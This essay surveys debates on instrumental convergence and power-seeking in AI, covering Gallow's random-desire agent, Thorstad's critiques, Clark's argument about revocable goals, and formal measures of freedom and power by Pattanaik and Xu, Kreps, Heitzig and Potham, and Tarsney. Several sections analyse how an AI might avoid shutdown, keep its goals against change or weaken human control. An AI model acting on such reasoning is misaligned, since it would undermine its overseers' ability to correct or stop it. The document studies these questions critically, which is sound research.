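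### Gallow: useful to have, or rational to pursue?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that resources, technology and so on would be useful from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Bostrom combines the two. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Predicting an AI's behaviour requires the second claim.

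To test it, Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with random desires. Sia's desire for each possible outcome is independent of its desire for the others, and no outcome is favoured in advance. If Sia chooses between two acts with different consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has three or more acts to choose from or makes a series of choices.

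Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over several outcomes, so it is seldom very high or very low. Suppose one act has a certain outcome and two others each have two equally likely outcomes. If the values of all the outcomes follow the same bell curve, Sia will choose the certain act about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Gallow sees no reason to think this favours gaining resources or technology, whose effects may be hard to predict.

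Sia is also likely to keep its desires in many simple cases. If it keeps them, it can later choose whichever of two prizes it prefers, but if it changes them, it will certainly take the first prize. Even if Sia cares about whether its desires change, keeping them gives it the better of two random values instead of one. If all three values are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the more general claim that an instrumentally rational agent must preserve its goals.

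The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes, today's is the best only one time in ten, so Sia will probably wait. This is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards survival or power in the ordinary sense. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Random desires make Sia more likely to play, because playing allows more possible futures.

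The roulette example depends on treating survival after one round and survival after two as different outcomes, which Sia may value differently. If Sia cared only about whether it lived or died, it would be just as likely to take the safe option as to play. Gallow has a reasonable defence of the finer division, since real agents may care about how things happen as well as how they end. But the result then depends heavily on which outcomes count as different, which is equally a problem for Gallow's biases and for POWER.

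Gallow also doubts that a bias towards more choices would lead Sia to eliminate humans, because other agents tend to create decisions, so a future without people may contain fewer choices. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) replies with an argument that does not depend on a distribution of goals. If people might revoke an agent's goal, the agent is less likely to achieve any goal that requires it to keep running. This gives the agent some reason to weaken human control, but Clark accepts that the argument does not show how strong that reason is compared with everything else the agent wants.

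### Thorstad: what follows from counting?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that money is useful for many goals but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Showing that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe therefore requires showing that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power is useful or that many agents will pursue some of it. Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that the step from there to disempowering everyone is a conjecture. This is fair, and Turner and colleagues also call it a conjecture.

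One of Thorstad's objections uses an example called Dreamland, which replaces the model's single shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland over entering any of the rooms. Either designers can make an agent harmless by offering it Dreamland, or a sensible agent will realise that all those states are much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, so the fact that shutdown is only one state doesn't show that the agent will avoid it.

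A defender could answer that the states of Dreamland are alike in ways that matter to most goals, while the outcomes available to an agent that stays active are not. This is probably true for the goals people are likely to give an AI, but the answer relies on knowing something about those goals, and the vote counts all reassignments of rewards equally.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearranged versions of them. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and 18 of them make a crime the best option. This doesn't mean the person was lucky to turn out decent, because upbringing and experience made most of those rearrangements very unlikely. Training may likewise make most rearrangements of an AI's values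 unlikely. Thorstad (2024) similarly complains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems assume almost nothing about an agent's designers, who will presumably use some judgement.

Turner and colleagues had already accepted part of this. They note that designers try to choose good reward functions and that some reassignments are more likely than others in practice, but they think it may still be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney argues that a default tendency still matters. If agents with most possible goals would seek power, then before anyone has used a new agent, it is hard to be very confident that training has removed the tendency. But Tarsney grants that the critics have shown that the claim lacks a satisfactory general formalisation. Clark also describes a 2023 argument by Krakovna and Kramar, who considered only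 goals consistent with an agent's training and concluded that the agent would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

Another disagreement is about whether an advanced AI would understand morality too well to make such mistakes. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every human tumours in order to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Turner argues that an AI may know what people want and still not do it if it has a different objective. The refusal is good evidence that the model understood the question, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if it had the power to act. In the working paper, Thorstad also distinguishes understanding from motivation, and insists that anyone who predicts a lack of moral motivation has to argue for it. Judging by the theorems alone, Thorstad is right, because they do not model how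 an agent acquires its goals.

### When the means becomes the goal

Most of these criticisms concern an agent that has some other goal and might seek power as a means. They are much less reassuring if a designer makes POWER itself the final goal. The designer has then told the agent to seek more options, so we don't need to infer that it will from what holds for most reward functions. An agent that wants only POWER also lacks the other values that keep Thorstad from robbing banks.

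The usefulness of POWER is also a weak reason to make it the target. Gallow observes that if "power" means an ability that an agent can have without giving anything up, it can never be a disadvantage, but the same is true of free birthday candles. Maximising POWER also brings back the problem of the missing destination. An agent at a junction with three permanent outcomes has a POWER of ¾, which drops to ½ as soon as the agent commits to one of them.

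An agent that maximises POWER can also act differently from agents with ordinary goals before any of them reaches a permanent outcome. Suppose a traveller can take a direct train to a station that serves two towns, or stop first at a village and then either stay for good or continue to the same station. The traveller has a long future ahead, and the permanent outcomes have independent uniform rewards. The village has a POWER of ¾ because it leaves three permanent outcomes open, and the station has ⅔ because it leaves two. But stopping at the village is best only if the traveller wants to stay there, which happens one time in three, and otherwise it wastes a step. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same numbers to show that the action with more POWER need not be the one that most goals favour. An earlier post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, had softened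 a claim that agents generally seek control over the future, because one of the results behind it was partly tautological.

Dreamland is a harder case for a designer who wants to use POWER as a target. If its network has 100 states and rewards are independent and uniform, entering Dreamland gives an agent a POWER of about 0.99, compared with ⅔ for a room that has two permanent outcomes. An agent that maximised POWER under this goal distribution would therefore enter Dreamland and never leave, even though an agent with a real purpose might see that nothing there served that purpose.

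## Counting options and attainable goals

An agent in Dreamland has high POWER because Dreamland contains many states, even if all of them amount to counting sheep. Economists met a similar difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice. They usually value an opportunity set, the set of options open to someone, by its best option. By this standard, a diner who always orders the fish loses nothing if the restaurant takes everything else off the menu. Economists who thought that the diner does lose something needed another way to rank opportunity sets. Many of them wrote down axioms, conditions that a sensible ranking should meet, and then proved which rankings meet them all.

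### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, rank finite sets of options by how much freedom they offer. They assume that the ranking is transitive, so if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. They then add three axioms:

1. All sets with only one option rank equally, because none of them leaves any choice.
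2. A set of two options ranks above a set that contains only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets leaves their order unchanged.

The only ranking that meets these conditions is the number of options.

The proof starts with small sets, here of ways to get to work. Axiom 1 makes {train} equal to {car}, so adding the bus to both makes {train, bus} equal to {car, bus} by axiom 3. Likewise, {bus} equals {bicycle}, so adding the car to both makes {car, bus} equal to {car, bicycle}. Therefore {train, bus} equals {car, bicycle}, although they share no options. Similar steps show that all pairs are equal, then all sets of three, and so on. Axiom 2 puts {train, bus} above {train}, so adding the car to both puts {train, bus, car} above {train, car}. Since sets of the same size are equal, any three options rank above any two. Repeating the argument puts every larger set above every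 smaller one.

Empowerment and POWER rank sets of permanent outcomes in the same order when an agent can go straight to any outcome in the set. This order is enough for choosing between sets the agent is certain to get, but an agent weighing risks also needs to know how much better one set is than another, which the axioms leave open. Suppose an agent can either choose from five permanent outcomes or take a gamble that leaves it with one or 32, with equal probability. An agent that maximises the expected number of options will take the gamble, which gives 16.5 on average. An agent that maximises expected empowerment will also take it, because the gamble averages 2.5 bits and five options give 2.32. An agent that maximises expected POWER will refuse, because the gamble averages 0.73 and five options give 0.83.

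### A blue car, a red car and hopping home

Counting treats near-duplicates as separate options. A blue car gives someone who can only take the train a new way to travel, while it gives someone who already has a red car little more than a choice of colours. But axiom 1 makes {train} equal to {red car}, so axiom 3 makes {train, blue car} equal to {red car, blue car}. Axiom 3 is a problem because the value of a new option depends on which options are already available.

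The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to the other two axioms. Sen imagines wanting to walk the short distance home from his office. In one case he is allowed to walk but not hop on one leg, and in the other he is allowed to hop but not walk. Axiom 1 implies that he is equally free in both cases, which Sen considers absurd, since he would much rather walk. Axiom 2 has a similar problem, because permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk. Sen concludes that assessing a person's effective freedom requires considering what the person prefers or has reason to value.

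An agent told to maximise the number of options will give up the ability to walk in exchange for two ways of hopping. A defender of counting could say that the person who may only hop has just as much freedom, but that this freedom is worth less. That may be a reasonable way to use the word "freedom", but it does not help someone who wants an optimisation target.

Counting also leaves out why an option is missing. Someone may be unable to become a footballer because of an injury, or because the state bans people of their race from playing. Many people would say the ban takes away more freedom than the injury. The difference matters less for a measure of capacity, because the person cannot play in either case.

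Pattanaik and Xu thought simple counting was too naive. Their theorem is still useful because it shows that anyone who rejects counting must also reject transitivity or at least one of the axioms.

### Similar options and reasonable preferences

One fix is to measure how varied the options are. The simplest version puts similar options into groups and counts the groups, so a train and ten cars of different colours count as two. Other versions measure how different the options are from one another, or how wide a range they cover. All of them require someone to specify which options are similar. Two cars that differ only in colour are the same to most commuters, but not to a taxi driver whose licence requires a black one.

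Another repair uses a set of reasonable preferences. In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden called an option significant if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would like it better than everything else in the set. Two principles seem to follow. Adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding an insignificant one makes no difference. Jones and Sugden proved that these principles conflict with the axiom that all one-option sets are equal. If every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping, the contradiction takes three steps:

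1. Walking is significant when added to hopping, so {walk, hop} ranks above {hop}.
2. Neither one-option set leaves any choice, so {hop} equals {walk}.
3. Hopping is insignificant when added to walking, so {walk} equals {walk, hop}.

Together, these put {walk, hop} above itself.

Which principle to give up depends on why freedom matters. Sugden later argued that adding a significant option can reduce the need for judgement. For example, someone with three job offers may have to think hard, but a fourth offer that is obviously better makes the decision easy. The fourth offer might be a loss if freedom matters because difficult choices develop character, but it is clearly a gain if what matters is the capacity to achieve goals. In that case, the principle to give up is that all one-option sets offer equal freedom, since a person whose only option is to walk home is better placed for every reasonable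 goal than one whose only option is to hop.

Pattanaik and Xu later proposed counting only the options that are best in the set for at least one reasonable preference. Suppose reasonable people want either exercise or speed, so some prefer to walk and others prefer the bus, and all rank hopping last. The set {walk, hop, bus} then counts as two. However, {hop} still counts as one, the same as {walk}, because hopping is the best option in a set with no others. A second version compares two sets after discarding any option that every reasonable person would rank below something in the other set. Under this version, {walk} counts as one and {hop} as zero.

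This second version deals with Sen's example, but only because somebody has decided which preferences are reasonable. Sen would use the person's own preferences, while Jones and Sugden would use those that reasonable people might have in the same position, which need not include the person's own. Hopping might therefore not count as an option even for somebody training for a one-legged race. For a designer, listing reasonable preferences is much the same as listing the goals that matter, and counting options was supposed to make that list unnecessary.

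### Flexibility as a sum over future tastes

People may also want to keep options open because they don't yet know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies someone who chooses a set of options now and picks one of them later. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of a person who must choose the menu today for a dinner several months away.

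Kreps assumes that there are finitely many options and that the ranking of menus meets two conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any part of it. And if adding some dishes to a menu makes it no better, adding them to a longer version of that menu must make it no better either. Kreps proved that any such ranking fits the formula

V(menu) = sum over tastes s of the highest U(dish, s) on the menu

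U(dish, s) is the utility of the dish to someone with taste s. The formula doesn't need separate probabilities, because multiplying all the utilities for a taste by its probability has the same effect.

Suppose a diner may be either hungry or queasy. A hungry diner values steak at 10, vegetable stew at 5 and fish at 4. A queasy diner values fish at 8, stew at 5 and steak at 1. The next table gives the value of each menu, first with these two possibilities and then with a third, that the diner has become a vegetarian who values stew at 6 and the other dishes at 0.

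| Menu | Two tastes | Three tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 12 | 12 |
| Steak | 11 | 11 |
| Fish, stew | 13 | 19 |
| Steak, stew | 15 | 21 |
| Fish, steak | 18 | 18 |
| Fish, steak, stew | 18 | 24 |

With two tastes, the stew adds 4 to the value of a steak menu but only 1 to a fish menu, because fish already suits a queasy diner. It adds nothing to a menu with both fish and steak. Fish alone ranks above steak alone, but fish and stew rank below steak and stew, so axiom 3 fails. Near-duplicates and worthless options add no value for the same reason. If a red car and a blue car are equally good for every possible taste, having both is no better than having one, and hopping adds nothing to walking if walking is at least as good for every taste.

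Adding the third taste changes the ranking of the menus, though the food is the same. The stew now adds 6 to a menu that already has fish and steak, and the menu with steak and stew now ranks above the one with fish and steak. The value of an option therefore depends on which tastes the diner considers possible, so a designer who wanted an agent to maximise Kreps's sum would have to supply the list of tastes. POWER likewise needs a goal distribution, because it takes the best result for each reward function and then averages.

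Kreps's theorem starts from a person's ranking of menus and derives a list of tastes that would explain it. This works even for a ranking that seems to ignore tastes. Dekel and colleagues consider a diner who simply prefers longer menus, and for three dishes they give two different lists of tastes that produce this ranking. A menu's worth is the sum of the values that each taste gives to its favourite dish on the menu. In the first list, each of three tastes values a different dish at 2 and the other two at 1, so menus with one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. In the second, each taste values the dishes at 2, 1 and 0, with the order rotating from one taste to the next, so the menus are worth 3, 5 and 6. Counting options therefore gives the same ranking as a particular, very even-handed assumption about goals.

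A person who counts options need not have any of these tastes in mind. Both lists produce the same choices, so the choices alone cannot show which list is correct, or whether either is. Dekel and colleagues solve part of this problem by including lotteries on the menu, such as a coin toss between fish and steak. Adding a particular coin toss to a menu can be useful under the second list but not the first, so the two lists then predict different choices. They prove that the set of tastes is essentially unique if the diner will rank lotteries by expected utility when choosing from the menu. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) gives a condition under which choices also reveal how likely the person thinks each taste is.

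A person can value flexibility even when they are certain what they like. Salvador Barberà and Birgit Grodal consider a diner who knows exactly what to order but worries that the restaurant will run out of some dishes. They proved that this kind of uncertainty can explain any ranking without ties in which more options are always better. Uncertainty about availability also gives the blue car some value to the owner of a red one, since the red car might break down.

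However, more options are not always better. Someone on a diet may prefer a menu without cake, and a very long menu takes effort to read. Dekel and colleagues therefore drop Kreps's first condition for most of their results and allow some tastes that make a person prefer fewer options.

### From options to attainable goals

These theories mostly assume that people get whatever they choose from the set. In practice, people can often only make a goal likely. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure of a person's power that takes this into account. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure for AI systems that aim to increase the power of many people, but the part that concerns one person can be used alone. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives a revised version with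 axioms that determine its form.

A goal is a set of states in which the person has what they want. For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person will attain it, with a discount for every step of delay. The probability comes from a model of what the person would actually do with that goal, including any mistakes, so the measure combines the person's skill with the openness of the situation. The person's power is

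power = log₂ [sum over all goals g of C(g)^ζ]

where ζ (the Greek letter zeta) is a number greater than 1. If a person can attain any one of k goals for certain and without delay, and has no chance of attaining any others, the power is log₂ k bits. In that case, the measure ranks situations by the number of attainable goals, as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does for options.

In the first version, Heitzig and Potham chose the logarithm partly for convenience and called that choice "somewhat arbitrary". The 2026 version derives the whole formula in four steps:

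1. Power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, and it rises smoothly as any goal becomes more attainable. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it makes no difference to which of them ranks higher. Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. These axioms force the measure to apply some function f to each C(g), add up the results and apply another function F to the total.
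2. Moving some probability of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This forces f to curve upwards, so that each extra bit of probability counts for more when the goal is already likely.
3. If every goal takes longer to attain, so that all the values of C(g) shrink by the same factor, the order of situations stays the same. Apart from constants, this leaves three candidates for f: a positive power of C(g), a negative power with its sign reversed, or a logarithm. The last two have no value for a goal with C(g) = 0, so f must be C(g)^ζ with ζ positive. The upward curve then requires ζ to be greater than 1.
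4. Power over two independent parts of life adds up. Someone who can choose any of four dinners and any of eight books has 32 combinations, and 2 bits plus 3 bits make 5. F must therefore turn multiplication into addition, which only a logarithm does.

The first step resembles Pattanaik and Xu's approach, since it ignores what the goals are and requires comparisons between two situations to disregard whatever they share. Sen's objection also applies here, because being able to hop home counts for as much as being able to walk. Heitzig and Potham accept this deliberately, since they want to find out whether an AI can be useful and safe without knowing what people want. They also suggest a compromise in which the AI learns about people's goals and gives the likely ones more weight. Such an AI would have a reason to value walking over hopping, but it would again need a goal distribution.

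### Why certainty gets extra weight

Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, A and B. Another can choose between two coin tosses, one that gives A or B and one that gives C or D. Ignore delays and count each final outcome as a separate goal. The first person can attain two goals for certain, so the sum in the formula is 2 × 1^ζ = 2. The second can give any one of four goals a probability of ½, so the sum is 4 × (½)^ζ. If ζ were 1, this would also be 2, and four half-chances would count the same as two certainties. With ζ = 2, the second person's sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so the first person has 1 bit of power and the second has 0.

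Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 because of a symmetry. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Someone who can choose any of them has 2 bits. If the same outcome happens whatever the person does, the power is 0 bits for any ζ, because one goal is certain and the others are impossible. If the outcome is completely random, each goal has a probability of ¼ and the power is 2 × (1 − ζ) bits. Heitzig and Potham regard the random case as one in which nature has all the power, so they want it to be as far below 0 as full control is above it. This gives −2 bits, which requires ζ = 2. (Their full model avoids negative values by also counting goals that the person has already attained.)

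The argument gives a neat scale, but it is not a strong reason to prefer a fixed outcome to a random one. The person has no influence in either case, and someone whose goal is equally likely to be any of the four outcomes will attain it one time in four. The preference for the fixed outcome comes entirely from the second step of the derivation.

That step also has a drawback when people do have some control. Suppose someone can attain one goal with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5. With ζ = 2, the sum is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. If the probabilities change to 1 and 0.4, the sum rises to 1.16, so measured power increases even though a person who wants the second goal is less likely to attain it. An agent that maximised this measure would have a reason to make easy goals perfectly reliable even if that made difficult ones harder to attain. Whether that is desirable depends on how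 useful it is to be able to rely on a plan, and whoever chooses ζ has to judge this.

### How it compares with empowerment

Empowerment and the new measure of power are both in bits, and they are equal when each action's outcome is certain. Heitzig and Potham proved that, for a single choice with ζ = 1, power is at least as great as empowerment. With a larger ζ, it is at least as great as a version of empowerment that subtracts (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. Both results assume that each final outcome is a separate goal and that the person always takes the action most likely to attain their goal. The table gives the values for three simple cases, including the earlier switch that fails 10% of the time.

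| Choice | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 | Empowerment | Empowerment with penalty, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two coin tosses with different outcomes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch that fails 10% of the time | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

With ζ = 2, power can be higher or lower than ordinary empowerment. It is lower for the coin tosses, where empowerment is 1 bit because the outcome always reveals which toss the person chose, even though the person cannot be sure of getting any particular outcome. It is higher for the faulty switch, because the person still succeeds nine times in ten. In both cases, power is closer to what people usually mean by being able to achieve a goal.

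The inequalities can fail if the person makes mistakes, because mistakes reduce the measured power but leave empowerment the same. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold for a series of decisions.

The new measure still has the problem of the blue and red cars. If the goals are "travel by train" and "travel by car", someone who can attain either has 1 bit of power. If the list has a separate goal for each of ten car colours, the same person has log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a list can distort the measure, by accident or because somebody manipulates it. They suggest instead making every state in the AI's model of the world a goal. This removes the need for a separate list, but a model that recorded car colours would still give a higher total than one that did not.

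## Whether one ranking can hold for every goal

Kreps's sum, POWER, and Heitzig and Potham's measure all require someone to choose the goals, and even an even-handed choice can affect how situations are ranked. The usual test of even-handedness is whether the goal distribution is permutation-invariant, meaning that it favours no outcome in advance. Tarsney shows that all such distributions agree on the order of some pairs of situations but not all, so even-handedness alone does not give a designer who chose capacity a single neutral ranking.

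### Situations as sets of lotteries

Tarsney considers a world with finitely many final outcomes, at least three, and an agent that maximises expected utility. A situation is again the set of lotteries that the agent's strategies can produce. The agent can choose between strategies at random, so the set includes every mixture of the lotteries in it. With three outcomes, all possible lotteries form a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes, and a situation is a convex region of this triangle.

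Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by picking its utility function at random from a goal distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must be permutation-invariant, give some probability to every region of possible utility functions, and give no probability to complete indifference, since an indifferent agent has no goals. Tarsney does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent or evenly spread, because ignorance gives no reason to think so.

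The result is a "random agent", which picks at random when its options are equally good. Tarsney then asks what different ways of having more power imply about the agent's choices, regardless of the distribution its utility function came from.

| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | Between X and Y, a random agent chooses X |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X allows every lottery that Y allows, and others | more often than Y |
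| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie inside X's set, with room to spare on every side | with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes in Y | at least as often as Y |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes in Y | more often than Y |

Suppose a traveller will end up in Rome, Paris or Oslo. One office sells tickets to Rome and Paris, and another sells tickets to all three cities, so the second has more power by inclusion. Travellers who like Oslo best choose the second office, and the rest have no preference between the offices and choose at random. If no two cities tie, a random traveller therefore chooses the second office two times in three. In general, a larger set contains some lottery outside the smaller one, and a straight boundary can separate that lottery from the smaller set. An agent whose utility increases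 with distance beyond that boundary prefers the larger set, and so do agents with slightly different utility functions. These functions fill a region, so a random utility function has a positive probability of being one of them.

Interiority gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose a booking system ignores the traveller's choice 30% of the time and picks one of the three cities at random, and a second system does this 10% of the time. The traveller gets the chosen city with probability 0.8 under the first system and about 0.93 under the second. Every traveller who is not indifferent prefers the second system, because it can improve on anything the first one offers.

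These two relations seldom apply, since most real choices close off some outcomes to open others. For example, the destinations offered by a ticket office that sells Rome and Paris do not include those of an office that sells only Oslo. The permuted relations allow Oslo and Rome to swap labels, and after the swap the first office's destinations do include the second's.

Permuted inclusion can leave random agents evenly split between two options. In Tarsney's example, one option is a fixed lottery that gives Rome, Paris and Oslo chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between two lotteries, with chances of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) in the same order. Swapping Rome and Paris turns the fixed lottery into the first of these. Oslo's chance is 1/6 in every lottery, so everyone who prefers Rome to Paris takes the fixed lottery, and everyone who prefers Paris takes the other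 option.

Permuted interiority restores an advantage for the larger set, but not a certain one. Suppose a ticket leads to Rome, Paris and Oslo with chances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A pass offers Paris for certain, an even chance of Paris or Rome, an even chance of Paris or Oslo, or any mixture of these. If Rome and Paris swap labels, the ticket's chances lie well inside the range the pass offers. A traveller whose utilities for the three cities are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution chooses the pass about 65% of the time. Someone who cares only about Rome takes the ticket, because the pass offers at most an even chance of getting there.

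### Two rooms that no ranking can order

All four relations leave many pairs of situations unranked, so it is natural to look for a complete ranking that fills the gaps. Tarsney proves that none can do so and still agree with what random agents choose. The proof uses a pair of situations that exists for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four outcomes, they are as follows:

- In room A, the agent rules out one outcome of its choice, and the other three have a chance of 1/3 each.
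- In room B, the agent raises one outcome of its choice to a chance of 1/2, and the other three have a chance of 1/6 each.

An agent that dreads one outcome (utility 0) and likes the others equally (utility 1) can get an expected utility of 1 in room A but only 5/6 in room B. An agent that wants one particular outcome and gives the others a utility of 0 can get 1/3 in room A and 1/2 in room B. The proof then takes four steps:

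1. A complete ranking must put A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A. A tie counts as both.
2. If it puts A at least as high, random agents must choose A at least as often as B under every goal distribution that meets the three conditions.
3. Suppose that 99% of the time the agent wants one outcome, equally likely to be any of the four, and that otherwise its utilities are independent and uniform. This distribution meets the conditions, but the agent chooses B about 99.5% of the time. The ranking therefore cannot put A at least as high.
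4. Now replace wanting one outcome with dreading one. The agent chooses A about 99.5% of the time, so the ranking cannot put B at least as high either.

Declaring a tie does not help, because a tie predicts that random agents choose each room equally often. Giving up transitivity does not help either, because the proof compares only one pair of situations.

The result does not depend on such extreme goals. Call the agent's utilities a, b, c and d, from best to worst. Room A is worth (a + b + c)/3 and room B is worth a/2 + (b + c + d)/6, so the agent prefers A exactly when b + c is greater than a + d. Tarsney describes agents as easy to please if they find most outcomes nearly as good as the best, and hard to please if they find most outcomes nearly as bad as the worst. Easy-to-please agents want a lower chance of the few very bad outcomes, while hard-to-please agents want a higher chance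 of the few very good ones.

Even if a distribution treats the four outcomes exactly alike, a mild lean toward low or high utilities is enough to change which room a random agent is more likely to choose. If each utility is the square of an independent uniform number between 0 and 1, low utilities are more common than high ones, and the agent chooses room B about 69% of the time. If each utility is 1 minus such a square, high utilities are more common, and the agent chooses room A about 69% of the time.

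The comparison of b + c with a + d also explains why permutation invariance cannot settle the question. Swapping utilities between outcomes changes which outcome is best but not the four numbers, so every reassignment favours the same room. Turner and colleagues count how many reassignments favour each option. For some goals all of them favour A, and for others all of them favour B, so the count supports no general claim about the two rooms. Permutation invariance makes every outcome equally likely to be the favourite, but it does not determine whether the agent has one favourite or three.

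Comparing the sizes of the two sets of lotteries does not help either. The sets are mirror images around the lottery that gives each outcome a probability of 1/4, so they have the same volume.

This is a problem for designers as well as for prediction. Suppose an agent must choose between rooms A and B before it receives its goal. Whichever room it ranks higher, it will do worse than it could have on some goals. If it chooses A and the goal is to bring about one particular outcome, its chance of success is 1/3, when B would have given it 1/2. If it chooses B and the goal is to avoid one particular outcome, its chance of success is 5/6, when A would have guaranteed success.

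### How the measures rank the rooms

Each measure described so far gives some answer for the two rooms, but the answers differ.

| Measure | Room A | Room B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 4 | 4 | tie |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.415 | 0.208 | A |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.6 | 0.6 | tie |
| Heitzig and Potham, one-outcome goals (bits) | −1.17 | 0 | B |
| Heitzig and Potham, two-outcome goals (bits) | 1.42 | 1.42 | tie |
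| Heitzig and Potham, three-outcome goals (bits) | 2 | 1.47 | A |

Empowerment is higher in room A because the agent's action gives more information about the outcome there. If the agent uses its four actions equally often, an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome in either room. Learning the action leaves 1.585 bits in room A and 1.792 in room B, so the agent has half as much empowerment in room B. But an agent that wants one particular outcome is 1.5 times as likely to get it in room B as in room A.

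Rooms A and B tie on POWER because the rewards are uniformly distributed. The best of four independent uniform rewards averages 0.8, and the others average 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Room A is worth (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6, and room B is worth 0.4 + (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/6 = 0.6. If each reward is the square of a uniform draw, B leads by 0.444 to 0.422. If each reward is 1 minus that square, A leads by 0.778 to 0.756.

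The figures for Heitzig and Potham's measure use ζ = 2 and no discounting. For one-outcome goals, the sum inside the logarithm is 4 × (1/3)² = 4/9 in room A and 4 × (1/2)² = 1 in room B. For goals that any of three outcomes would satisfy, it is 4 × 1² = 4 in room A and 4 × (5/6)² ≈ 2.78 in room B. The axioms behind the formula don't contradict Tarsney's result, because they define how power depends on a given list of goals and don't require random agents to seek power. The designer still has to choose the list. The simplest choice, giving each final outcome its own goal, favours room B, but in their 2025 paper Heitzig and Potham thought such goals too specific for complex environments.

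Even if a measure covers every possible goal, its designer must still decide how much an uncertain success should count. Tarsney considers a measure that takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability that the agent can give it, and averages the results. The two rooms tie on this measure, at about 0.65. With the same list of goals, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives room A 3.02 bits and the other room 2.90, because it squares the probabilities and so gives extra weight to certainty.

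### What no-free-lunch theorems add

Tarsney's Proposition 5 may remind some readers of the older no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert and Macready proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible objective functions. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) notes that people in operations research already knew the principle intuitively.

Suppose four closed boxes hold prizes of different values and every arrangement is equally likely. Any rule that never opens the same box twice must open 2.5 boxes on average to find the best prize, even if it takes account of the prizes already found. But if the prizes always rise in value from one end of the row to the other, the best prize must be in one of the end boxes, and a rule that opens those first needs 1.5 on average.

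In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for search algorithms to tie on a finite set of equally likely functions. The set must be closed under permutation, which means that rearranging the values of any function in it gives another function in it. A goal distribution that spreads its weight equally over such a set is permutation-invariant.

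The no-free-lunch theorems do not imply that all situations are equally good when averaged over all goals. They concern algorithms that have to discover the objective by trying things, while measures such as POWER assume that the agent knows its goal. With independent uniform utilities, every outcome averages 0.5, so a policy that doesn't depend on the goal averages 0.5 in either room. An agent that knows its goal averages 0.6 in either room, and would average 0.8 if it could choose any outcome for certain. The theorems don't rule out this gain of 0.1 or 0.3, which comes from the agent's ability to steer towards what it wants.

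No-free-lunch theorems matter for measures of skill, which have to compare agents that learn. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes the equivalent result for classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into classes. For every probability distribution on which a classifier does well, there is an inverse one on which it does badly. If all distributions are equally likely, no classifier beats random guessing on examples it has not seen. A measure of general skill that weighted all learning problems equally would give every learner the same score. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence avoids this by giving more weight to environments with short descriptions.

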